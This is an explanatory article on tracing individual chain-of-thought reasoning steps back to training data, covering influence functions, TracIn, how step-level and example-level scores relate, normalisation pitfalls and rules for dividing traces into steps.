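# Tracing Individual Reasoning Steps in Chain-of-Thought to Training Data

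## What does it mean to trace a reasoning step to training data?

A chain-of-thought trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A step is a contiguous stretch of the trace that counts as one unit of reasoning. Tracing a step to training data means looking for the training text that made that step likely. It is a form of training data attribution, which estimates how removing or reweighting particular training data would change a model's output. This matters to people who choose training data, and to people who want to know whether a model worked something out or repeated a passage from its training set.

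In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) give a short example of a reasoning trace. They asked a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 and to think step by step. The model first worked out the expression in parentheses, writing "7 - 4 = 3", then multiplied 3 by 7 and gave 21 as the answer. How to divide a trace into steps is a matter of choice, but here each line of working can count as one step.

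Different parts of the first step may come from different training texts. The model might have learned to start inside the parentheses from a school worksheet, and it could have learned the subtraction from any number of pages. The phrase "let's evaluate" may well come from another source, such as sample answers written for a chat assistant. A single score for the step combines all of these influences.

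### How a model comes to write a trace

Training runs in stages, each with its own data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the data is also published. The first stage, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of each actual token, added up over the text. A shorter run on 100 billion tokens then concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and already includes some reasoning traces.

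Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but changes the text to questions with worked traces. A stronger model often writes these traces, which is called reasoning distillation. Olmo 3 then goes through preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally through reinforcement learning. There, the model samples its own responses, called rollouts, and an automatic check or another model scores them. The update makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same basic order, without preference training, for a model of about 1.5 billion parameters.

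Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of a source because it updates the parameters using text the model itself wrote. A search for the origin of "7 - 4 = 3" could therefore end at the model's own earlier answer to a similar problem. Access to the training data is a more basic obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues point out that their release lets people trace reasoning back to the original training data, which outsiders can't do when a developer publishes only the finished parameters. Even with the data, researchers still have to work out which of the trillions of tokens mattered.

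Once trained, the model writes a trace one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the input for the following prediction. Everything that comes before a given step, including the question and the earlier steps, is the step's prefix. If $s$ is a step made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and $c$ is its prefix, then

$$\log p(s \mid c) = \sum_j \log p(s_j \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{j-1}).$$

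The goal of step attribution is usually to explain this number, with the text held fixed. A model trained on different data might answer (7 - 4) * 7 in quite different words, but we can still give it the original prefix and compute the probability of the original step.

### The counterfactual, and why nobody computes it in full

The definition of attribution rests on an experiment called counterfactual retraining. We remove the worksheet from the training set, train again with everything else unchanged, and compute the log-probability of the step under the new model. If the log-probability has dropped, the worksheet supported the step, and the size of the drop measures how much. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually justify methods that need less compute by their agreement with targets of this kind.

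The experiment is too expensive to run on a large model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Ruis and colleagues wanted scores for 5 million documents, and retraining a model like Olmo once per document would cost nearly $14 trillion.

Even one retraining per document would not be enough. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters if the starting values or the order of the data differ, and this noise can easily exceed the effect of a single document. For one check, *LoRIF* (2026) removed only 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Repeating everything with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs.

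Averaging over seeds also changes the question a little, because the average describes what a training recipe tends to produce rather than the particular model that produced the trace. For this reason, *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining is an important target but not the only ground truth. A user puzzled by one trace presumably cares about the model that produced it.

Duplicates cause a different problem. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, observe that deleting one of several near copies is likely to change nothing, even when the copies together are influential. Simple subtractions surely appear many times in a web-scale corpus, so each page containing "7 - 4 = 3" could have an effect near zero while the pages as a group account for the whole step.

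Attribution also differs from text search, so a page that contains the step word for word is only a candidate source. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared its attribution method with BM25, a classic keyword-search formula. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the attribution method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction of it. Many of those passages only reinforced common names or typical kinds of answer.

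### Influence functions

The standard shortcut comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning. Instead of deleting a training example $z$, they imagined giving it slightly more weight and asked how the trained parameters $\theta$ would shift in response. Calculus answers this without any retraining. For a measured quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a step, the influence of $z$ is

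$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

On the right, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the training example $z$, and its gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. On the left, the gradient of $f$ gives the measured quantity's response to a small change in each parameter. The product is large when training on $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that also changes the step's probability.

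The term between them is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H$ describes how sharply that loss curves upward as the parameters move in a given direction. Its inverse shrinks movements that would raise the loss a lot and enlarges those that would raise it only a little. Koh and Liang showed the effect of this term on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7 when they left the term out, but many of the harmful images turned out to be 7s when they included it.

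The sign of the score depends on the choice of $f$. Koh and Liang measured the loss on the test example, so helpful training examples get negative scores. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses log-probability, which reverses the sign. From here on, an influence score is the estimated change in the text's log-probability when a training example gets more weight, so a positive score means that the example makes the text more likely.

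The score is the rate at which the step's log-probability changes with an example's weight in training. One example in a training set of $N$ has weight $1/N$, so removing it should change the log-probability by about minus the score divided by $N$. If a document in a set of one million has a score of 500,000 for the step "7 - 4 = 3", removing it should lower the log-probability by about 0.5, reducing a probability of 0.50 to about 0.30.

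The estimate is accurate for simple models. Koh and Liang tested it on a basic classifier of handwritten digits, using one test image that the classifier got wrong. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the classifier each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. This doesn't hold for large neural networks, because many settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before it converges.

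Grosse and colleagues, who scaled the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, accept that influence functions often match the results of retraining poorly in such networks. Their scores instead approximate a more local effect, which is how the finished parameters would move if $z$ got a little more weight, with a penalty on large changes to the parameters or to the model's existing outputs. They expect the scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. This is a serious gap for reasoning, because if the habit of starting inside the parentheses took shape halfway through pretraining, scores computed at the end may reveal little about the texts that started it.

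$H$ is also very large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 billion billion entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC) makes the calculation feasible by approximating the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a better-behaved matrix related to $H$. It treats the layers as independent. Within each layer, it replaces the full block of the matrix with two much smaller matrices, built from the layer's inputs and from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, and EK-FAC stores about 3 million numbers instead.

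EK-FAC does not reduce the other large computation, which is computing a gradient for every candidate training text. Grosse and colleagues estimate that a pass over a full pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they searched only a fraction of the corpus and processed many queries in each pass.

### TracIn

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training process itself. Whenever the model trains on $z$, the parameters move a small distance, and the loss on the text of interest goes up or down slightly. Adding up those reductions over every use of $z$ gives its influence. Since nobody stores the parameters after every update, the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$ with step sizes $\eta_i$:

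$$\text{TracIn}(z, s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(s, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_i).$$

Here $L(s,\theta)$ is the negative log-probability of the step given its prefix. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the score is positive and an update on $z$ also lowers the loss on $s$. This matches the earlier sign convention, and the formula needs no minus sign because both factors are gradients of losses.

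TracIn is easy to implement, and it handles duplicates better because it credits each copy for the updates that copy produced, even if another copy could have replaced it. But it is a cruder approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using gradients only at selected checkpoints may hurt accuracy. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, though Garima and colleagues expect the checkpoint formula to keep the same form for optimizers with different update rules, such as Adam. Later variants rescale each gradient component by its typical size, which Chang and colleagues show is equivalent to using a simplified, diagonal Hessian, so the two methods differ less in practice than their formulas do.

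### Three questions under one name

Researchers also speak of credit for steps when they ask other questions, such as which steps of a trace led to the answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one unit of the question or the trace at a time and measure how the log-probability of each later unit changes. Deleting "7 - 4 = 3" would presumably make "3 * 7 = 21" less likely. This method doesn't change the parameters or use the training set.

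In reinforcement learning, "credit assignment" means deciding which parts of a rollout a reward should reinforce. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on this problem. The reward typically arrives only at the end, after about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and the popular algorithm GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same credit. If a rollout computes "7 - 4 = 4" and then "4 * 7 = 28", its answer is wrong, and GRPO penalizes both steps equally even though the multiplication is correct. *InT* (2026) describes the ideal as a learning signal that reflects each step's unequal contribution to the outcome.

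Here we are concerned with which training data produced a step. This is a separate question from how much the step matters to the answer or how much reward it deserves. A step can determine the answer even if the model learned to produce it from thousands of ordinary pages. Reward is relevant in one way, because rollouts are training data for the model's later outputs, and the credit given to each token in a rollout determines how strongly that token changes the parameters.

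The word "step" does not always refer to a step of written reasoning. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split training-data influence across a looped transformer's repeated internal passes, which involve no written reasoning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), "step-level" attribution refers to updates during reinforcement learning.

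Attribution links generated text (the test side) to the training text that receives credit for it (the training side), and a study can divide either side into smaller pieces. Ruis and colleagues computed one score for each pair of a whole response and a whole document, which is example-level credit. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) scores individual sentences and tokens in the traces used for fine-tuning, but on the test side it averages over 100 correct answers. Its scores therefore show which training sentences help a model reason well in general, not why it wrote any one step. Linking the step "7 - 4 = 3" to a particular line of a worksheet would require dividing both sides, which few studies have tried.

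## How does credit for a step differ from credit for a whole example?

An influence score for a whole response is the sum of separate scores for each step and the final answer. A document with a total near zero may therefore greatly increase the log-probability of one step and decrease that of the next by almost as much. The separate scores are easy to derive because the log-probability of a text is a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

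Call the question $q$ and the response $r$, and cut the response into consecutive pieces $s^{(1)}, \ldots, s^{(K)}$. The last piece is the final answer and the others are the steps of the trace. If $c^{(k)}$ is the prefix of piece $k$, then

$$\log p(r \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(s^{(k)} \mid c^{(k)}).$$

Write $f_k$ for the $k$-th term on the right and $f$ for the total. The influence formula multiplies the gradient of $f$ by the inverse Hessian and the training gradient, and neither of those depends on how we cut the response. So the score splits in the same way:

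$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\sum_{k} \nabla f_k^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z) = \sum_{k} \mathcal{I}_{f_k}(z).$$

The split is exact for EK-FAC scores, because approximating $H$ doesn't affect it as long as every piece uses the same approximation. It is also exact for TracIn, and Kaissis and colleagues prove a matching result for the internal passes of looped transformers. Counterfactual retraining splits the same way if the text stays fixed, since the change in the text's log-probability between the original model and the retrained one equals the sum of the changes on its pieces.

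Some computational shortcuts make the sum over steps inexact. To save memory, Ruis and colleagues compress their test gradients with an approximate singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest patterns in a matrix. The patterns kept for each step can differ from those kept for the whole example, so steps compressed separately would add up only approximately. Random projections, another common way to shrink gradients, are linear and keep the sum exact.

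### An example with three documents

Suppose a model responds to (7 - 4) * 7 with the steps "7 - 4 = 3" and "3 * 7 = 21", followed by the answer. The scores below are invented. Each is the change in log-probability from the same small increase in a document's weight.

| Document | Step 1: "7 - 4 = 3" | Step 2: "3 * 7 = 21" | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
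| B | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| C | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.24 |

Document A could be a worksheet of problems like (9 - 5) + 2. Training on it makes the model more likely to start inside the parentheses, but also more likely to add afterwards. Document B could be a multiplication table, and document C could be a page of neatly worked answers that helps a little at every step.

C has the highest total and A the lowest, but A has by far the highest score for the first step. Its score of +0.30 makes that step about 35% more probable, while its −0.25 makes the multiplication about 22% less probable, and the response as a whole becomes only 7% more probable. Someone who had only the totals and wanted to know why the model started with the parentheses would look at C first, and in a ranking of five million documents they might never get to A.

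A document can have the highest total credit for an example without having the highest credit for any one step, because small amounts add up across steps. This is more likely in longer traces. A document that adds 0.08 to each of 50 steps has a total of 4, more than a document that adds 3 to the step containing the key idea and nothing to the others.

A's score is negative because the worksheet makes an addition more likely after the parentheses. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so the multiplication becomes less likely. This can happen even if the worksheet contains no mistakes.

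### Splitting the training document too

The loss on a training document is also a sum over tokens, and Kou and colleagues use this to give every training token its own score. We can group the tokens into segments, such as lines or sentences, and write $L_m$ for the loss on segment $m$ given the text before it. Each pair of a training segment and a piece of the response then has a score

$$T_{mk} = -\nabla f_k^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_m.$$

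These scores form a table. Adding up a column gives the whole document's score on one step, and adding up a row gives one segment's score on the whole response. The grand total is the usual example-level score. For document A, with invented numbers again, the table might look like this:

| Segment of A | Step 1 | Step 2 | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractions in parentheses | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.26 |
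| Additions after them | +0.02 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.19 |
| Whole document | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Ruis and colleagues' scores correspond to the bottom right corner, apart from a division discussed below. Kou and colleagues' scores correspond to the right-hand column, averaged over many answers. Only the inner cells connect a line of the worksheet to a particular step.

A cell describes what happens if the model learns slightly more from predicting a segment. Deleting the segment is a different intervention, because the lines after it would lose part of their context. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their token scores ignore a token's role as input, and they score whole sentences by removing them instead. The effects of separate deletions also don't generally add up to the effect of deleting the same segments together, because near copies can substitute for each other.

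Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, come closest to computing the full table. They avoid the Hessian by randomly moving the parameters around their trained values and recording the loss on every token after each move. If the losses on a training token and a test token tend to rise and fall together, the training token gets a positive influence score (in the sign convention used here). The scores are covariances, which add up over tokens as losses do, so the cells sum to the score for the whole pair of texts.

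They computed these scores for every pair of tokens in samples from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Strongly related pairs included "She" and "elle", and "3" and "three". The scores are token-level on both the training side and the test side, but the texts were ordinary corpus passages, not traces written by the model. Applying the method to reasoning would require running it on traces and adding up the scores for the tokens in each step. Grouping tokens would also make the results easier to read. A 512-token document and a 300-token response have 153,600 token pairs, but dividing the document into 16 segments and the response into 3 pieces leaves only 48 pairs.

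Ordinary gradient comparisons contain a similar table. For a single linear layer, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, write the inner product of two gradients as a double sum over token positions:

$$\langle \nabla L(z), \nabla L(r) \rangle = \sum_t \sum_u \langle a_t, a'_u \rangle \, \langle g_t, g'_u \rangle.$$

Here $a_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$ of the training text, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the response. A term is large when the layer receives similar inputs at the two positions and both losses would fall if its output moved in the same direction.

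The correct score for the step "3 * 7 = 21" starts from the log-probability of that step alone and sums the terms at all positions up to the end of the step, including those in the question. Adding up only the terms at the step's own positions gives the wrong number for two reasons. First, the model uses information from earlier positions when it writes the multiplication, including the "3" at the end of "7 - 4 = 3", so part of the gradient of the multiplication's log-probability is at those earlier positions. Second, part of the gradient at the multiplication's own positions comes from the answer that follows.

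### Normalised scores don't add up

Researchers often divide influence scores by some measure of size, because a long text has more loss to change and raw scores are therefore hard to compare between short and long answers. But after the division, the step scores may no longer sum to the score for the response.

The simplest case is dividing each score by its length in tokens. Suppose step 1 has 10 tokens, step 2 has 5 and the answer has 1. Document A's scores per token are then 0.03, −0.05 and 0.02, which add up to zero, but its score per token on the whole response is 0.07 divided by 16, or about 0.004. The whole-response score is now an average of the three scores, weighted by each piece's share of the tokens.

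Ruis and colleagues instead divide by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Less predictable completions have higher information content. They needed this to compare reasoning questions with factual questions, and one divisor per completion works well for that purpose.

Using a separate divisor for each step can make a document seem more important to one step than another, even when it changes both log-probabilities equally. Suppose step 1 carries 1.5 nats, step 2 carries 0.5, and document C changes each log-probability by 0.08. C then scores 0.053 per nat on step 1 and 0.16 per nat on step 2, so it seems to matter three times as much for the multiplication in step 2. If the answer carries another 0.4 nats, C scores 0.10 per nat on the whole response, well below the sum of its three separate scores.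 The problem is worst for steps that the model is almost sure of. A step with a probability of 99% carries only 0.01 nats, so the division multiplies its score by 100.

A training example's step scores still add up to its score for the whole response if all of these scores are divided by the same number. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, divides each score by the size of the training sentence's gradient so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate the ranking. This can change the order of the training examples, but the divisor is the same for every step of a response, so an example's step scores would still add up. Dividing by a property of the step instead keeps the order of the training examples for that step but changes how the step compares with other steps.

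Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two gradients by their sizes. If a model has two parameters, the gradients of two steps are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the gradient of a training example is (1, 0), then the cosine is 1 for the first step and 0 for the second. The gradient of the whole response is (3, 4), which has length 5, so its cosine with the training gradient is 0.6. Calculating 0.6 from the step scores of 1 and 0 requires the sizes of the gradients.

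LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosine similarity so that long answers don't dominate. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested what affects this similarity. They put the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. Different benchmarks in the same format had an average cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark in two different classes of format had a cosine near zero.

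These were gradients of whole answers to fine-tuning questions, but steps could have the same problem. "7 - 4 = 3" has a very recognisable layout and could match other short equations for that reason alone.

Two other practices also produce scores that can't be meaningfully summed. Kreer and colleagues convert their covariances into correlations for display, which makes the strength of different pairs comparable, but correlations aren't additive. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a training token by the absolute difference between its log-likelihoods under updated versions of the model. This shows which tokens react strongly but not in which direction. Document A's two segments score +0.26 and −0.19 on the whole response, and their absolute values sum to 0.45 instead of 0.07. It is better to store the raw signed table and normalise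 a copy when a comparison requires it.

### Fixed prefixes and total effects

Every score so far keeps the prefix fixed. The score for "3 * 7 = 21" shows which training data made that step likely, given that the model had already written "7 - 4 = 3".

A step has to be scored with the text that actually preceded it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write a nonsense word. In each of three training runs, the gradient of that word in the model's responses had a cosine of between 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from places where the word really occurred. When the target instead put the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Scoring a step as a separate text could therefore give a score with the wrong sign.

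But we might also want to know why the model took this kind of step at all, and we can't learn that by holding the prefix fixed. Suppose the model solves (7 - 4) * 7 in one of two ways. With probability 0.6 it starts inside the parentheses, and then writes "3 * 7 = 21" with probability 0.9. Otherwise it multiplies out the expression to get 49 - 28, and that step never appears. The step therefore appears in 0.6 * 0.9 = 54% of responses.

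Suppose we add a document D that only teaches the model to start inside the parentheses. D raises the probability of that first move from 0.60 to about 0.66, an increase of 0.10 in log-probability, and has no direct effect on later steps. Its score on the multiplication is therefore zero when the prefix is fixed. But the multiplication now appears in about 60% of responses, also an increase of 0.10 in log-probability, because D makes the model more likely to reach the point where that step makes sense.

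The difference is clearest when a model makes an error. If it writes "7 - 4 = 4" and then "4 * 7 = 28", the fixed-prefix score for the second step points to pages that teach 4 * 7 correctly. But finding the source of the wrong answer requires the data behind the faulty subtraction.

### Deriving the total effect

Let $E$ be the set of all responses that contain a step of the kind in question, and let $P(E)$ be the probability that the model writes one of them. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning relies on this fact, which is called the log-derivative identity. It gives

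$$\nabla P(E) = \sum_{r \in E} p(r \mid q)\, \nabla \log p(r \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathbf{1}_E(r)\, \nabla \log p(r \mid q)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E(r)$ is 1 if the response contains the step and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $P(E)$ turns this into an average over the responses that contain the step:

$$\nabla \log P(E) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla \log p(r \mid q) \,\big|\, r \in E\big].$$

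Putting this gradient into the influence formula gives a training example's total effect on the step. This effect is the average of the example's scores on whole responses that contain the step.

The text after the step drops out of the average because it can't change whether the step appeared. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the average gradient of their log-probability is zero. This leaves only the score on the step plus the scores on everything before it.

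If we assume for simplicity that the model in the three-document example can reach the multiplication only through the exact wording of step 1, document A's fixed-prefix score on the multiplication is −0.25, but its total effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05. A makes the multiplication less likely once the model has dealt with the parentheses, but slightly more likely to appear overall. C's effect doubles from 0.08 to 0.16, and B's stays at 0.20.

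The total effect also includes effects on wording. A document might make the model write "3 * 7 = 21" more often and "3 times 7 is 21" less often. Its score on the first version would be positive, but its effect on whether the model multiplies 3 by 7 could be zero.

For the steps of a chain-of-thought trace, this is a derivation, not an established method, but the same mathematics is already used for robots. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) study which demonstrations make a robot succeed when it learns by imitation. They prove that a demonstration's influence on the expected outcome is an average over the robot's attempts. Each attempt contributes the demonstration's summed influence on the individual actions, multiplied by +1 for a success or −1 for a failure and divided by the length of the attempt. Replacing the outcome with "the response contains this step" gives essentially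 the formula above.

The method worked well for choosing data. In a simulated benchmark, robots trained on less than a third of the data matched the state of the art. This result is encouraging, but success at a task is easy to recognise, and we can't tell from it whether the estimates would be accurate for one kind of step in a long trace.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for reinforcement learning in *A Snapshot of Influence*. One of their targets is the log-probability of a given action in a given state, where the state corresponds to a fixed prefix. The other is the expected return over everything the agent does. They say this is harder to work with because returns vary a lot between attempts, and because changing the parameters also changes which states the agent reaches, so there is no fixed test set. They therefore use states sampled from a recent snapshot of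 the agent and measure how much better than average each action was.

A similar approach should work for traces. We could sample many responses from the finished model, keep those with the step, and average their gradients up to the end of the step. That average is a single test gradient, so scoring the training data takes no more compute than it does for one response. Rare steps would be a problem, because a step that appears in 2% of responses leaves only about 20 useful traces out of 1,000. The sampling must also follow the model's own probabilities, and many common sampling settings change those probabilities to favour likely tokens.

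Retraining experiments can capture changes in the prefix more directly. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), each retrained model writes two intermediate results, and the experiment then measures the log-probability of the correct final answer. If removing some data leads the model to a wrong intermediate result, the correct final answer becomes less probable, and the experiment attributes that drop to the removed data. The measurement covers only one prefix per model, because the model always picks the most probable intermediate result. It would miss a change that made the right intermediate result less probable but still more probable than any other.

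How far the two kinds of score differ depends on how strongly later steps rely on earlier ones. Wei and colleagues, who measure this within a trace, found signs that the first and last steps have special influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses a related problem, tracing generated text back to the prompt. Its method includes influence that passes through all the earlier generated tokens, because methods that skip these indirect paths credit the wrong parts of the prompt. Neither study covers training data, but training data can also affect later steps through earlier ones. If the first step largely determines what follows, documents that shaped it may have large total effects on every later step but fixed-prefix scores near zero on all of them.

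## Where does one reasoning step end and the next begin?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step, according to *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi et al., 2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early. The definition they choose depends on the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Most rules for dividing a trace into steps come from work on grading, shortening or filtering traces. An attribution study can borrow these rules to divide either the generated trace or the training text that receives credit.

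### Sentences and blank lines

The simplest rule ends a step at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space. Abbreviations such as "Dr." produce false boundaries, and an equation on its own line may have no full stop. Belkhiter and colleagues also consider a sentence too small a unit for mathematics, where one step often takes several sentences.

The most common rule splits a trace at blank lines, meaning two newline characters in a row. Reasoning models tend to put blank lines between thoughts without being told to. Wei and colleagues also use this rule, but they merge neighbouring steps in longer traces until at most 100 remain, because their deletion tests would otherwise need too much computation. A trace with 250 paragraphs therefore ends up with steps of two or three paragraphs each.

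Splitting a chain of thought at blank lines often separates text that belongs together. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) shows a trace in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) notes that blank lines also occur in the middle of code, long derivations and lists of cases, and that the rule works poorly for a model that uses single newlines. It therefore splits at a blank line only if a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before it. This keeps "we have:" with its equation, but an equation without a full stop also stays attached to whatever follows it.

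Steps split at blank lines vary widely in length. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Belkhiter and colleagues counted about 187 steps per trace, averaging 39 tokens each, for a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same delimiter with a different model and got about 31 steps of 310 tokens on the same benchmark. Some of this gap may come from tokenization. Many tokenizers merge a full stop and the blank line after it into one token, which a program will miss if it looks only for the plain blank-line token.

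### Marker words

Another rule starts a new step at each word that suggests a change of direction. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) uses a list of such words that includes "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". A trace that contains none of them counts as a single step. The steps join back into exactly the original text, so an attribution that uses them doesn't lose or double-count tokens.

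A word that marks a turning point in one model's traces can be mere habit in another's. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that small distilled models often use "But" as conversational filler. It therefore counts "But" as a turning point only after a blank line and in longer phrases such as "But wait" and "But alternatively".

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a separate list of markers for each model. People chose the markers with suggestions from GPT-5 Mini. The method also merges very short pieces, because "first" and "so" can belong to a single argument. On 545 GPQA traces from one model, 91.5% of the steps matched boundaries drawn by GPT-5 Mini. Another 8.4% should have been divided further, and fewer than 0.1% were divided too finely. The agreement is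 good, but the test didn't cover code, and it wasn't independent because GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the markers.

Marker words indicate hesitation better than they indicate progress. If a model solves a problem without changing its approach, it might never write "Wait", and the whole solution would count as one step. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls keyword rules anthropomorphic because the places where a person would seem to pause may not be the most useful places to divide a model's output.

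### Low confidence and high entropy

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) divides reasoning into steps using the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, rather than the layout of the text. It sets a threshold so that about 2% of tokens fall below it, and cuts at those tokens. The 2% figure comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how much of human thinking is deep thinking, so there is no particular reason to prefer it to 1% or 5% for a language model.

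These boundaries are very different from paragraph breaks. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the mathematics data were newlines, while 21% were inside mathematical expressions. In code, 80% were in comments, although comments made up 19% of the tokens, and most of those comments contained plans for the lines that followed. The rule seems to find places where the model could continue in different ways, but it can also split an equation, leaving "7 - 4 =" in one step and "3" in the next.

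Liu and colleagues describe the low-confidence token as a possible starting point for a new step, but their formal definition makes it the last token of the old one. This inconsistency matters for attribution because unlikely tokens carry most of a step's information, so moving the boundary by a single token could shift much of a step's influence score to the neighbouring step.

A similar rule uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. *RREDCoT* warns that high entropy may reflect only a choice between synonyms. For example, a model might give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities, then write the same equation after either word. *RREDCoT* instead splits the trace at newlines or other generic markers, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until it reaches the number of pieces the researcher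 chose.

Confidence and entropy depend on the model's parameters, which is a problem when attribution compares several versions of a model. After counterfactual retraining, some tokens will cross the threshold, so the new model would divide the same trace differently. The checkpoints used in TracIn would also divide it differently from one another. The solution is to mark the boundaries once, using the model that wrote the trace, and keep them fixed.

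### Boundaries drawn by a language model

A language model can also read a finished trace and insert the boundaries, which should allow it to take meaning into account. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the boundaries change when the model runs again, and because the model may alter the text while copying it. An altered trace is useless for attribution, since the scores would be for sentences that the original model never wrote. A program can detect changes to the text by removing the boundary marks and comparing the result with the original, but checking how stable the boundaries are takes several runs.

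Xiong and colleagues train the reasoning model to mark its own steps, which they call chunks. They first sample traces from the model and have a language model divide them, without changing any text, according to three principles. A chunk should have a single purpose, its lines should form a continuous chain of reasoning, and a new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving an equation to checking the answer. They then fine-tune the original model on the divided traces, and it learns to write opening and closing tags as it reasons.

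They report that this doesn't reduce the model's performance and that it produces fewer, more complete steps than blank lines do. But "a single purpose" is open to interpretation. Solving (7 - 4) * 7 could count as one purpose, or the subtraction and the multiplication could count as two.

Fine-tuning also changes the model that an analyst wants to explain. The tags become part of every later step's prefix, and the divided traces become new training data that also influences the model. For an existing trace, using the fine-tuned model only as a separate tool for finding boundaries would be safer. Prompting a model to write a special token between steps takes less compute, but Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable because models haven't been trained to do it.

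### Does it matter which rule researchers use?

In direct comparisons, researchers judge the rules by how well they serve some other task, and the differences are often small. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to shorten traces by penalizing the number of steps. The trained model averaged 64.72% accuracy and 3,477 tokens when steps were split at marker words, compared with 64.91% and 3,415 tokens when they were split by a confidence rule.

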